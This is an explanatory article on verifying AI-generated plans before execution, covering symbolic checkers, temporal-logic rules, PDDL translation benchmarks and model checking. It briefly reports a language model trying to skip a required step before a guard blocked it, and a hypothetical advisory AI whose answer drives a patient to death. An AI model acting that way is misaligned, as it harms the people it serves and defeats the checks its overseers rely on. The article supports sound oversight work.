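# Checking AI-generated plans against human values and constraints

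## What does it mean to check a plan after it has been generated?

Checking a plan after generation means examining a finished plan before anyone carries it out, to see whether it does what people want and avoids what they forbid. The planner may be a person or a conventional planning program, though in most recent work it is a large language model that writes the plan as text in reply to a request. A separate person or program then examines the plan and decides whether it goes ahead.

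Checking plans matters more now that language models take actions as well as write text. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of systems in which a model chooses actions and their order. Such systems now operate in software engineering, healthcare and customer service, where a mistaken medication recommendation or an unauthorised payment can do irreversible harm. A plan is easy to discard while it exists only as text.

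### Plans, traces and specifications

In the simplest case, a plan is a finite sequence of actions, written π = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ). For example, a language model might propose three steps for a household robot that has to fetch a potato: open the fridge, take the potato, close the fridge. A checker needs an *action model* to test this plan without running it. The model describes each action's preconditions, which must hold before the action, and its effects, which are the changes it makes. The checker begins with the starting state s₀, checks that it meets the first action's preconditions, applies the effects to get a new state s₁, and moves on to the next action.

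| | Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | (start) | | fridge shut, potato inside, hand empty |
| s₁ | a₁: open the fridge | fridge shut | fridge open, potato inside, hand empty |
| s₂ | a₂: take the potato | fridge open, potato inside, hand empty | fridge open, potato in hand |
| s₃ | a₃: close the fridge | fridge open | fridge shut, potato in hand |

The sequence of actions and states from s₀ to s₃ is the plan's *trace*. The trace is a prediction, made before anything in the kitchen has moved, and it is only as accurate as the action model used to produce it. Plans can also branch ("if there is no potato, look in the cupboard"), and then each branch has its own trace.

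The checker also needs a *specification*, φ, a written statement of what the plan must achieve and avoid. For the potato, φ might require that at the end the robot is holding the potato and the fridge is shut. The checker then tests whether π ⊨ φ, read "the plan satisfies the specification", which is true when the trace meets every condition in φ. Dantas and colleagues use this notation and write φ in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about order and time.

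An older definition, from *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004), distinguishes executable plans from valid ones. A plan is *executable* if each action's preconditions hold when the action begins. It is *valid* if it is executable and its final state satisfies the goal. If the model puts "take the potato" first, the plan is not executable, because the fridge is still shut. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) uses this mistake to introduce its checker for household robots. If the model leaves out closing the fridge, the robot can still carry out the plan and get the potato, but the plan breaks φ. A checker that tested only for executability would accept it.

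The actions of software agents have preconditions too, and many concern information. *Prefix Executability* (2026), a paper on agents that call software tools, describes a verifier that rejects a plan if a step uses a value that no earlier step has looked up, or calls a tool that needs an authorisation the plan never obtains.

Both requirements on the potato plan are *constraints*, conditions that a plan either meets or breaks. *Values* are harder to test because a plan can satisfy them to different degrees, and they can conflict. For example, someone may also want the robot to let little cold air escape and to handle the door gently, but moving fast to keep the cold in may make it handle the door less gently. Howey and colleagues met the same difficulty in practical planning, where goals could be "technical, political, ambiguous, prioritized, secretive or changeable". They left such goals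 to human planners and used their program to check whether the resulting plan would at least run.

### The plan filter

A checker is part of a *plan filter*. A *generator* produces a plan, and the *checker* accepts it, rejects it, or gives it a score to be compared with a threshold. An accepted plan goes to an *executor*, the robot, program or person that carries it out. A rejected plan is discarded or sent back for repair, and a repaired plan must pass a new check.

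How much a rejection helps the generator depends on the feedback that comes with it. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes feedback ranging from "try again", to naming one fault, to listing every fault. In the system of Bui and colleagues, the checker stops at the first impossible step and returns a categorized reason, such as an attempt to pick up an object before finding it. The language model then rewrites the faulty part of the plan. The checker in *SCOPE* (2026) reports the position of the failing action, the conditions that action lacked and the goals that remain unmet.

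There are three kinds of checkers. Symbolic checkers apply explicit rules to the plan's trace, as in the potato example. Learned checkers are trained models, very often a second language model instructed to judge whether the plan is acceptable. Combined checkers use both methods. Typically, a language model translates between ordinary language and formal notation, and a symbolic program determines whether the plan is acceptable.

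A symbolic checker can be very small. The one Bui and colleagues built has about 250 lines of Python, calls no language model, and checks each plan in 0.008 milliseconds.

### Soundness and completeness

A checker can pass a plan that should fail (*false acceptance*) or fail a plan that should pass (*false rejection*). A *sound* checker never accepts a plan that breaks the specification, given a correct action model. A *complete* checker accepts every plan that meets the specification. Either property is trivial to get alone, because a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. It is difficult to get both at a useful speed, for rules that people care about. Dantas and colleagues found no approach that is sound and complete, scales to large problems, keeps the meaning of the original requirements and leaves the agent useful.

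A sound checker can still approve a bad plan, because it checks the plan against a specification and an action model, and either can be wrong. In the table above, the robot closes the fridge while holding the potato. The action model allows this because its only precondition for closing the door is that the door is open. If the real robot needs a free hand to push the door, the checker will still approve the plan, but the robot will be unable to close the fridge. The specification can also be incomplete. If a carton of eggs sits in front of the potato, a plan that sweeps the eggs onto the floor will pass, because the specification does not mention eggs.

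Whether a plan counts as correct depends on how the planning language is read, and even specialists read it differently. Howey and colleagues observed that two planning programs, each proved sound by its developers, could still give conflicting results about which plans were correct, because each proof relied on the developers' own reading of the language. A shared checker let everyone test plans against the same reading.

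Completeness also has two senses. A checker may be complete while the plan filter as a whole is not, since the filter can only accept plans that the generator produces. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that a system built on a language model gets its soundness from the checkers, while its completeness depends on whether the model ever proposes a good plan. If the generator is weak but the checker is sound, the system returns few plans or none, but any plan it returns satisfies the specification.

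### Four moments at which safety can be added

Checking finished plans is one of several places to intervene, and real systems often use more than one.

Developers can intervene during training, before the model generates any plan. Dantas and colleagues give the example of Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles and train a model to conform to them. This changes which plans the model tends to generate, but it does not block a bad plan if the model still generates one.

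A system can also intervene before the plan is complete. Bui and colleagues' planner divides a task into two to five sub-goals and writes the steps for one sub-goal at a time. The checker examines the steps for each sub-goal before the model writes the next set, so that a mistake about the fridge does not carry over into the cooking. This all happens before the robot moves, so checking during generation is not always clearly distinct from checking afterwards.

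A checker that runs between generation and execution can examine the whole plan before anything irreversible has happened. It can catch a fault in step nine that makes step one a bad idea. This requires a complete plan, which many agents never have because they decide on each action only after seeing the result of the last. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 15 involve checking before execution, but most of those need a finite workflow that someone has laid out in advance.

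Finally, some checks happen during or after execution. A *runtime monitor* examines each action just before the executor performs it. It can handle plans that develop during execution, but it cannot judge actions that the system has not yet generated. Eight of the reviewed studies use this method. Another six analyse the record after the task has ended, which is useful for audits and later training but too late to prevent harm.

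Dantas and colleagues use "post-hoc" only for this analysis of finished tasks. Other writers use it for any check after generation, including one made before the first action. The phrases "after generation" and "after execution" avoid the confusion.

*Soteria* (2026) shows why a system might check at two of these moments. Only plans that have passed formal verification may run. In one recorded execution, the cancellation plan was fine, but the language model executing it tried to skip a required step. A guard blocked the call and returned a list of the actions available at that point, and the model then took the proper route.

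### Where the idea comes from

The engineering side began in classical planning, the branch of AI in which programs search for action sequences that reach a stated goal. In 1998 researchers proposed a common notation for such problems, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), and Drew McDermott wrote a simple validator for it. Howey, Long and Fox then built VAL for the third International Planning Competition, where entrants' programs produced several thousand plans, too many to examine by hand. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003) explains that, for the basic form of the language, a validator can simulate a plan from beginning to end because the plan is finite. (Whether checking is easier than planning in general is a harder question.) SCOPE, a system from 2026, still uses a validator of this type.

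VAL was soon used to check plans written by people. Howey, Long and Fox (2005), in *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations*, tried it on plans for Beagle 2, a small Mars lander with a jointed arm and tight limits on battery power. The model of the lander included nearly 70 possible actions. In their example, a human planner wants the lander to photograph a rock named "peanuts" through its microscope. VAL rejected the plan because nothing in it focused the microscope or brought the arm to the rock, and proposed an action to fix each fault. The human could accept, change or refuse the proposals and submit a new plan. The lander had failed on arrival in December 2003, so the study tested this way of working outside a real mission.

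A separate line of thought started from worries about very capable AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, and leaves the decision to the user. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, but leaves the driver free to ignore it. He argued that because nearly all software separates calculation from execution, advanced AI could do so too, and that this would make it far safer.

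Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the institute. His *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* concentrates on the step that Karnofsky had treated as easy, displaying the plan so that a person can judge it. A chess program's full explanation for a move is a tree of billions of positions. If a program recommends a DNA sequence to cure cancer, people may be unable to confirm that the protein folds as predicted. Requiring the plan to be understandable also makes the program search for outputs that have a certain effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will soon die of it, and the patient's despair on reading this leads to their death, which ends both the disease and the expense. Yudkowsky concluded that "Just make suggestions" remains an informal English instruction until someone specifies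 the mathematics.

The essayist Gwern objected on different grounds. According to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, Gwern held that AIs confined to computation in support of humans would be less intelligent and less efficient than ones that act. The deployments that Dantas and colleagues describe support Gwern on what developers would choose to build, since developers did connect their models to tools that act. Karnofsky's narrower point still holds, because a developer can stop a system between proposing and acting. But the developer must deliberately choose to do so, and Yudkowsky's question of who can judge the proposal remains.

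Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) gives part of an answer by dividing the work further. Generative models produce many different plans on request, independent critics compare them and help to select one, and other systems carry it out in small steps under budgets and deadlines. Most of the plans are discarded, as most outputs of generative models already are. Drexler's user has several evaluations that do not come from the planner, whereas Karnofsky's must judge one recommendation alone. An opaque plan is also less of a problem when others are available, and Drexler considers a poor explanation a good reason to reject a plan. Rejecting opaque plans works as long as at least one good plan can be explained. If the critics cannot understand any effective plan for a task, the person in charge must either do without one or accept one that the critics could not properly evaluate.

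All these schemes are attractive because they do not require trust in the generator. As Kambhampati and colleagues argue most plainly, if the checker is sound, an accepted plan is just as correct whether a careful expert or an unreliable model wrote it. This argument does not depend on the claim in their title that language models cannot plan, which rested on models from 2024 and earlier. It also means that one checker can serve many generators. When Bui and colleagues added their checker to several different planners in a household simulator, the share of steps that succeeded rose for every planner. The largest increase was 0.11, for a planner with no checks of its own. The increase was 0.02 for their own planner, which already used the checker internally. The simulator measured success independently of the checker's rules.

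Such an arrangement shifts trust to the specification, the action model and the checker. An engineer can read 250 lines of rules in a way that nobody can read the weights of a language model. But the rules in that program only cover doors, hands and whether an object is within reach, not what the people in the house would object to.

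## How are values and constraints written down for a checker?

A checker can reject a plan that people would object to only if someone has written the objection in a form that a program can test. These forms range from a list of banned actions to a collection of examples, and each leaves out some objections.

### Forbidden actions and states

A ban on an action is the easiest rule to test, because the checker only has to look for that action in the plan. But a ban can also block harmless uses of the action. For example, "Never delete a file" protects irreplaceable documents, but it also stops an agent from deleting files that have copies elsewhere.

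Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, wrote their rule about states instead. In their example, a software agent receives an order to bring disk use below 90% and obeys by deleting documents that have no backup. Their rule, *dont-disturb*, takes a condition C, such as "this file exists or has a copy on tape". A plan obeys the rule if, for every file:

if s₀ ⊨ C, then sⱼ ⊨ C for every later state sⱼ

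The plan "delete the file" fails this test, and "copy the file to tape, then delete it" passes.

The rule compares each state with the starting state, so the agent is responsible only for damage it causes. If a private file is already readable by everyone, the agent may leave it that way. Any set of such rules is therefore consistent, because a plan that changes nothing obeys them all. But Isaac Asimov's First Law, which gave the paper its title, also forbids a robot from letting people come to harm through inaction, which dont-disturb does not. For example, a robot that leaves tablets where it found them, within a child's reach, breaks no dont-disturb rule.

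Weld and Etzioni added a weaker rule, *restore*, for conditions that may stop holding during a plan as long as they hold again at the end. For example, an agent may uncompress old mail files to search them if it compresses them again afterwards.

### Rules about order and time

Many rules concern the order of events, and for these researchers use temporal logic. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out what its operators mean when a trace has a last state, as the trace of a plan does. The two most common operators are:

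- **always φ** (□φ): φ is true in every state from the current one to the last.
- **eventually φ** (◇φ): φ is true in at least one state from the current one to the last, and the current one counts.

A plan satisfies a formula if the formula is true in the starting state s₀.

Temporal logic was first used to reason about programs that may run forever, and some formulas change their meaning when the trace is finite. On an infinite trace, "always eventually φ" means that φ keeps recurring, but on a finite trace it means only that φ is true in the last state, because there is no later state in which φ could occur. On a finite trace, "eventually always φ" also means that φ is true in the last state.

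Suppose a care robot has the rule "after giving a dose, lock the medicine cabinet". Two formulas look like reasonable translations:

- **Existence formula:** ◇dose → ◇locked ("eventually dose implies eventually locked")
- **Response formula:** □(dose → ◇locked) ("always, dose implies eventually locked")

The robot now proposes a plan in which it never locks the cabinet.

| State | Action just performed | dose | locked |
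|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | (start) | no | yes |
| s₁ | unlock the cabinet | no | no |
| s₂ | take out the tablets | no | no |
| s₃ | give the dose | yes | no |
| s₄ | leave the room | no | no |

The existence formula is true of this plan because, starting from s₀, a dose occurs at some point (s₃) and the cabinet is locked at some point (s₀, before the robot touched it). The formula doesn't require the locking to come after the dose. The response formula is false. The checker tests it at every state, and it fails at s₃ because a dose occurs there and the cabinet is unlocked at both s₃ and s₄. If the robot locks the cabinet before leaving, the plan satisfies both formulas.

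Both formulas are standard patterns. *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, 2014) lists them as "responded existence" and "response" among the rules that businesses use to describe their processes. The response formula allows two doses followed by a single locking. A stricter pattern from the same list, "alternate response", forbids a second dose until the robot has locked the cabinet after the first. The response formula also allows the robot to lock the cabinet and then open it again. To prevent that, the rule must also require the cabinet to be locked in the last state. A plan that never gives the medicine satisfies all these formulas, so the goal has to include the dose.

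De Giacomo and Vardi show that temporal logic of this kind cannot express some simple counting rules, such as that an event must fall on an even-numbered step. It also describes only what happens in a trace, so it cannot express what would have been possible. For example, it cannot express the reasonable requirement that a patient could have called for help at any moment, because that concerns actions that the plan does not contain.

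### Weights, rankings, principles and examples

All of the rules so far are pass-or-fail. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) extended the standard planning language with rules that a plan may break for a penalty. The user marks these rules as preferences and gives each a weight, and the checker adds up the weights of the broken ones. In one example, keeping a truck clean throughout has weight 10, a preference that includes delivering a package to Paris has weight 5, and a third preference has weight 1. A plan that breaks the second and third preferences has a total penalty of 6, which is better than the 11 for a plan that breaks the first and third.

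This settles conflicts between preferences, but only after someone has chosen the numbers. The wording of a preference also affects how violations are counted. "All the tourists visit Paris" counts as violated once whether one tourist misses Paris or nine do, while "each tourist visits Paris" counts one violation for every tourist who misses it. The position of "all" in the formula can therefore determine whether harm to many people is treated as worse than harm to one. The language also has no degrees of violation, so a truck that is dirty for a minute counts the same as one that is dirty all day.

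A numerical utility can express degrees of harm, such as a small spill being less bad than a large one. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) describes each state s by a list of measured features φ(s) and gives it the reward R(s) = w·φ(s), where the weights w represent how much someone cares about each feature. The value of a course of action is the total reward it is expected to bring, with later rewards usually counting for less. This kind of utility handles absolute prohibitions poorly, because enough small benefits can outweigh any harm with a finite weight.

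To judge a plan by its score, a checker also needs either a threshold that someone has set or alternative plans to compare it with. Weld and Etzioni found this problem in rules about using as little of a resource as possible. To confirm that a plan uses the least, an agent may have to examine every other plan that reaches the goal.

Ranking values avoids the need for weights. Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb rules above the user's order, and the order above restore rules. Their agent refuses to free disk space if the only way is to destroy documents, but it will leave a file uncompressed, breaking a restore rule, if the order requires it. No gain on a lower-ranked value can make up for a loss on a higher one. This suits irreplaceable documents but becomes unreasonable when the higher rule is trivial in a given case and the task is urgent.

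People can also leave a value in ordinary language. Asimov's laws are written principles of this sort, as are the lists that developers use in Constitutional AI. "Do not injure a human being" covers cases that nobody listed in advance, which no formula above can do. In exchange, the words do not come with a test, and a person or a language model must judge whether a given plan injures someone. (Some moral principles have enough structure for a program to compute them directly from a plan.)

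Finally, people can supply examples instead of a rule. Brown and colleagues call values *explicit* if their holder can write down a reward function, and *implicit* if the holder can only show what they would do or choose between two courses of action. Most people's values are implicit. A learning algorithm can infer weights from their choices, but it can't identify a unique reward function, because infinitely many lead to the same best behaviour. The inferred function is also limited to the features the algorithm starts with. If no feature records whether there are eggs on the floor, the checker can't learn to penalise plans that leave them there, however many examples it gets.

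### Translation by language models

Few people can write temporal logic or PDDL, so many systems have a language model translate from ordinary language. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) is a benchmark for translation into PDDL, built from 145,918 pairs of English task descriptions and correct PDDL versions. The language model receives the description and the action model, and must write the starting state and the goal.

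Marking the answers is difficult because the same task can be written correctly in many ways. A goal may state that the robot's hand ends up empty, or omit this because the rest of the goal implies it. The Planetarium program turns both versions into graphs of objects and facts, adds the facts that the goal implies, and tests whether the graphs match when the objects are renamed.

GPT-4o produced valid syntax in 96.1% of cases and a solvable problem in 94.4%, but it produced the correct problem in only 24.8%. The best model that Zuo and colleagues trained for the task reached 34.2%. A planner would have found plans for most of the wrong problems, and a validator would have approved those plans. Some errors did not come from misunderstanding the task. For example, models often declared types for objects in domains that do not use types, and scores rose considerably when the grading ignored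 this.

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models on samples of 60 problems. Each model could revise its answer up to twice after automatic feedback.

| Model | Source | Correct, no worked example | Correct, one worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Zuo and colleagues | 24.8% | – |
| Gemma 2 27B, fine-tuned | Zuo and colleagues | 34.2% | – |
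| GPT-4.1-mini | Rosa and colleagues | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Rosa and colleagues | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Rosa and colleagues | 100% | 100% |

The revisions explain little of the improvement, since Opus 4.7 got 96.7% right on its first attempt without an example. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the whole field, but the 2024 scores they cite as evidence no longer reflect the best models' performance.

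Planetarium is a narrow test, though. It supplies the action model and covers only three classical domains (stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles), as *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out. Rosa and colleagues also tried problems with durations, quantities and something to minimise. At least 93% of the problems that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 wrote passed every automatic check, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference version. The comparison is strict, and a mismatch can be harmless. But some of the errors that Rosa and colleagues describe are real, such as leaving out the quantity to be minimised.

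The usual standard for temporal logic is semantic equivalence. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) defines two formulas as equivalent if exactly the same traces satisfy both. The existence and response formulas for the medicine cabinet are not equivalent, since the plan in the table satisfies only one of them.

Scores on this standard vary widely, and correct meaning is evidently much harder to enforce than valid syntax. The specialised translator in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced valid syntax 93.7% of the time and an equivalent formula 27.8% of the time. The best general model in the comparison reached 15.4%, but the general models date from 2024. *LTLGuard* (2026) improved a small model, Mistral-7B, by restricting it to valid syntax and showing it relevant examples. Valid formulas rose from 10.0% to 92.8%, and correct ones from 7.1% to 38.5%.

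More recent models do better on rules with a clear structure. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), they usually succeeded within a few attempts when a rule had a recognisable trigger, response and time span, as the medicine cabinet rule does. They did worse on a rule that only the person who started a group call may talk and the others may only listen. Their formulas often covered only the speaker or only the listeners.

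### False assurance and its remedies

Some translation errors become apparent when the planner runs. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery problem in which the model omitted the fact that a road connects two places. The truck could not move, so the planner found no plan, and this failure indicated which fact was missing.

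A forgotten constraint has the opposite effect. If the model leaves out the rule about the cabinet, the problem becomes easier to solve, more plans pass, and no error message appears. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance, because the proof is correct but concerns the wrong property. The proof may even make matters worse by giving people a reason to stop looking for mistakes.

Automatic feedback does not reliably help, because it mostly tests whether a specification works. On one set of problems, Rosa and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini's revisions raised the share of specifications that passed all the automatic checks from 40.0% to 41.7%, but lowered the share that matched the reference from 66.7% to 56.7%. One of those checks was a language model that compared the specification with the English description. The researchers reviewed 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with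 13. In the other 11, it had accepted 3 unfaithful specifications and rejected 8 faithful ones.

Limited evidence suggests that asking a person works better. Dantas and colleagues report that translation into temporal logic was correct in 86.11% of cases when a user could resolve ambiguities in a dialogue, and in 44.4% without the dialogue. For the medicine cabinet, a useful question would be "Does it count if the cabinet was locked before the dose?" Rosa and colleagues left such dialogues to future work, so there is no comparable figure for the models that now do well on Planetarium.

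A person can also validate a formula one clause at a time. For the group call, the reviewer would expect one clause about the speaker and another about the listeners, and would notice if either were missing. This method is weaker when each clause is translated back into English, because the translation may restore the ambiguity that caused the error. "If the robot gives a dose, the cabinet gets locked" is a fair paraphrase of both cabinet formulas, so a reviewer who approves it could be approving either. Showing the reviewer the plan in the table and asking whether it should pass would reveal which formula they intend.

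### Why values are harder than constraints

These remedies work only if someone knows what the rule should be and can recognise a bad translation of it, but with values there is often no such person.

Much of what people want goes unstated until something violates it. Weld and Etzioni imagine a construction robot told to fill a pothole. It does so but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. The person who gave the order would not have thought to mention the steamroller, and a clarification dialogue might not bring it up either, since the order is clear. Rules such as dont-disturb and restore help because they cover many tasks, but they protect only the conditions that someone has listed.

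Values also depend on context in ways that are hard to list. Keeping a cabinet locked is good, except when the patient has an asthma attack and the inhaler is inside. Whoever writes the rule can add exceptions for inhalers and visiting nurses, but cannot know when the list is complete. A written principle such as "keep the patient safe" covers the exceptions without naming them, but it needs a judge to decide whether a plan follows it.

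When values conflict, the formal languages can record a trade-off but don't help users choose one. A PDDL3 user, for example, has to decide how many units of fuel a clean truck is worth. People who can easily say which of two plans they prefer may have no such number in mind, and their answers may not fit any single set of weights.

People also disagree. The patient may want to keep the key to the cabinet, while a daughter who fears an overdose wants it locked. Weld and Etzioni recognised that users could have different notions of harm. They also asked when an agent should prevent a person from harming herself, but answered only in part. The specification can include a weight for the patient's independence, but the daughter and the patient would choose different weights. Someone has to decide whose weight the checker uses before it checks any plan.

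Brown and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming one human whose reward function is the standard. Within that assumption, they ask whether a short test, like a driving test, could establish that a robot shares the human's values. They define a robot's policy π′, its rule for choosing an action in each state, as ε-value aligned if

V\*(s) − V^π′(s) ≤ ε for every state s

Here V\*(s) is the highest expected value, under the human's reward function, that any policy can achieve from state s onwards, and V^π′(s) is the expected value of the robot's policy from the same state. The robot's policy must come within ε of the highest value from every starting state, and alignment is exact when ε = 0.

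They prove that an efficient test for exact alignment exists if the robot is rational, meaning that it always picks the best action according to some reward function, and if that function weighs the same features as the human's. The tester can ask for the robot's weights, its rewards or values in particular states, or its preferences between courses of action. Asking only which action it would take is not enough for an exact result. The test also has to exclude some reward functions that are compatible with good behaviour. A robot that gives everything zero reward might behave perfectly, but every other policy would be just as good under its reward function.

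Passing the driving test certifies everything the agent would do in that environment, including in situations the tester never tried. A plan check certifies only the plan, so a robot whose plan passes today may propose a dangerous one tomorrow. But the driving test assumes that the robot maximises a fixed reward function and answers questions about it truthfully. This is hard to establish, and nothing guarantees that a language model does either. A plan check needs neither assumption. Both methods depend on how well the human's values are written down. If the daughter's reward function and rules leave out the patient's independence, the robot and its plan can both pass even though the patient loses access to the cabinet.

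## How does a symbolic checker test a plan against a rule?

A symbolic checker first simulates the plan to get its trace. It then runs the trace through a small automaton built from the rule, and the automaton's final state gives the verdict. No step depends on anyone's judgement, so the same plan and rule always get the same verdict.

### Simulating the plan

Suppose a care robot proposes four actions: take the key, unlock the medicine cabinet, give the dose and leave. The rule is the response formula □(dose → ◇locked), under which a locked cabinet must follow every dose. The checker has this action model:

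| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| take the key | robot in room, key on hook | key in hand | key on hook |
| unlock the cabinet | robot in room, key in hand, cabinet locked | – | cabinet locked |
| give the dose | robot in room, cabinet not locked | dose | – |
| leave | robot in room | – | robot in room, dose |

The fact "dose" means that the robot has just given the medicine, so the next action removes it.

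As in the potato example, the checker simulates the plan one action at a time. It deletes the facts each action removes, inserts the facts it adds, and keeps the rest. Howey and colleagues note that an executable plan produces exactly one trace.

If the robot doesn't have the key, the simulation stops at "unlock the cabinet". VAL then compares the action's precondition with the state part by part, because real preconditions can be long, and a message that the action failed is enough only in simple cases like this one. Howey and colleagues give the example of a factory machine with a complicated start condition that fails only because nobody has switched the machine on. If an action needs several facts at once, VAL lists all the missing ones, and if any one of several would do, it lists them as alternatives. For the robot, VAL would advise making "key in hand" true. Finding an action that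 does this is easy when only one can, but in the worst case it is as hard as planning from scratch.

Some conditions have to hold throughout an action. For example, the battery of the Mars lander Beagle 2 had to stay above a minimum level while solar panels charged it and instruments drained it. Testing only the start and end of the action can miss a violation in between. Howey and colleagues give the example of the condition t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for times t between 0 and 3. The expression equals 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at t = 1. VAL checks such a condition by looking for the points where the expression crosses zero, so it can handle only expressions for which it can find every crossing, mainly polynomials.

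### Running the trace through an automaton

The automaton reads the trace one state at a time and has a few internal states of its own, or modes. The cabinet rule needs two: *clear*, when no locking is owed, and *owed*. The automaton starts in clear and follows these instructions at each state of the trace:

- If the cabinet is locked, go to clear.
- If the cabinet is not locked and "dose" is true, go to owed.
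- Otherwise, stay in the same mode.

The plan passes if the automaton is in clear after the last state.

| State | Action just performed | Key in hand | Locked | Dose | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | (start) | no | yes | no | clear |
| s₁ | take the key | yes | yes | no | clear |
| s₂ | unlock the cabinet | yes | no | no | clear |
| s₃ | give the dose | yes | no | yes | owed |
| s₄ | leave | yes | no | no | owed |

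Every precondition holds, so the plan is executable, but the checker rejects it because the automaton ends in the owed state. The trace is the *counterexample*, a specific sequence of events that breaks the rule. It also helps with the repair, because it shows that the obligation begins at s₃ and that nothing afterward meets it. Locking the cabinet before leaving returns the automaton to the clear state, but if the robot tries to lock it after leaving, the simulation stops because the robot is no longer in the room.

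De Giacomo and colleagues give an algorithm that builds such an automaton from any formula of this logic. It splits a formula into requirements on the present state and on the rest of the trace. "Eventually locked" is true if the cabinet is locked now, or if there is a next state and "eventually locked" is true there. "Always ψ" requires ψ now and, if there is a next state, "always ψ" from there on. After each state, some set of formulas remains to be met, and each distinct set becomes a mode. The cabinet rule produces only two modes, clear and owed. The set for clear contains just the rule itself, which stays in force throughout, and the set for owed also contains "eventually locked". A trace can end while an "always" is still in force, provided no "eventually" is unmet.

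In the worst case, the number of modes grows exponentially with the length of the formula. Joining rules with "and" also multiplies their modes, so a single automaton for ten three-mode rules could have 59,049 modes. A checker can avoid the multiplication by running the ten automata separately, since a plan satisfies all the rules exactly when it satisfies each one.

Developers can use an existing tool, VAL, instead of writing their own checker. The cabinet rule corresponds to a standard PDDL3 constraint called "sometime-after", and VAL covers PDDL3, according to King's College London's *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*.

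Testing one fixed sequence of actions takes little computation. A plan of n actions needs at most n rounds of precondition tests and n + 1 automaton steps per rule, so a plan twice as long takes about twice as long to check.

### Branches and uncertain outcomes

Suppose the robot adds the missing step, so that it gives the dose, locks the cabinet and leaves, but the bolt sometimes jams. The action model now lists two outcomes for locking, so the plan has two possible traces. The automaton ends in clear if the bolt catches and in owed if it jams. Nobody knows beforehand which will happen, so the checker can approve the plan only if both traces pass. It rejects this plan, and the counterexample includes the outcome as well as the actions: take the key, unlock, give the dose, lock (the bolt jams), leave.

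The number of paths doubles with each independent two-way branch, so ten branches give 1,024 paths and twenty give more than a million. Random testing is a poor substitute for examining them all. If both outcomes of each of ten branches are equally likely and only one path breaks the rule, 100 random runs will miss that path about 91% of the time. A loop with no limit on repetitions makes a complete list of paths impossible. If the robot keeps trying the bolt until it catches, each possible number of attempts is a separate path.

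*Model checking* avoids this by exploring states instead of paths. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) applies it to everyday plans written by GPT-4, and describes it as systematically exploring every state that a system may encounter. The checker needs a graph of the possible states, the transitions between them and the facts that are true in each state. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), a language model writes this graph from a plan in ordinary language, and the model checker NuSMV searches it.

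The search works on pairs, each made up of a state of the world and a mode of the automaton:

1. Start with the pair (s₀, clear).
2. Follow every possible transition from each pair, and record any new pair.
3. If a transition leads to a pair already on record, go no further from there, because the same things can happen next whichever path led to it.
4. If a pair combines the end of the plan with the mode owed, reject the plan and retrace the steps to that pair to get a counterexample.
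5. If no new pairs remain, accept the plan.

The search can now handle the loop with the bolt, because a second jam leaves everything as it was after the first and the search does not need to follow the loop again. The plan passes because the robot leaves only once the cabinet is locked. But this result does not account for the possibility that the bolt jams for ever and the robot never leaves. De Giacomo and colleagues state the usual assumption, called fairness, that an execution does not stay in a loop for ever.

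### State explosion

Exploring states rather than paths saves work only if different paths lead to the same state. Suppose a robot chooses between two corridors ten times, and the corridors meet again after each choice. There are 1,024 paths but only 31 positions, counting the start and, for each choice, two corridors and a meeting point. If the robot instead leaves each of ten drawers open or shut, the 1,024 paths end in 1,024 different states, and the model checker has to examine them all.

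A set of n facts that can each be true or false allows up to 2ⁿ states, which is more than a billion for 30 facts. Researchers call this growth *state explosion*. In the main example of Lee and colleagues, a family counsellor has to walk three relatives, one at a time, from a waiting room to a counselling room without leaving certain pairs alone together. Four people in two rooms allow 16 arrangements, which a computer can search instantly, but each additional relative doubles the number. States also multiply when several agents act at once, so three robots with 20 states each can have 8,000 joint states.

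According to De Giacomo and Vardi, the computation needed for model checking may grow exponentially with the length of the formula, but not with the size of the state graph. Checking a short rule on a large graph is therefore manageable, but the graph can be exponentially larger than the description of the plan.

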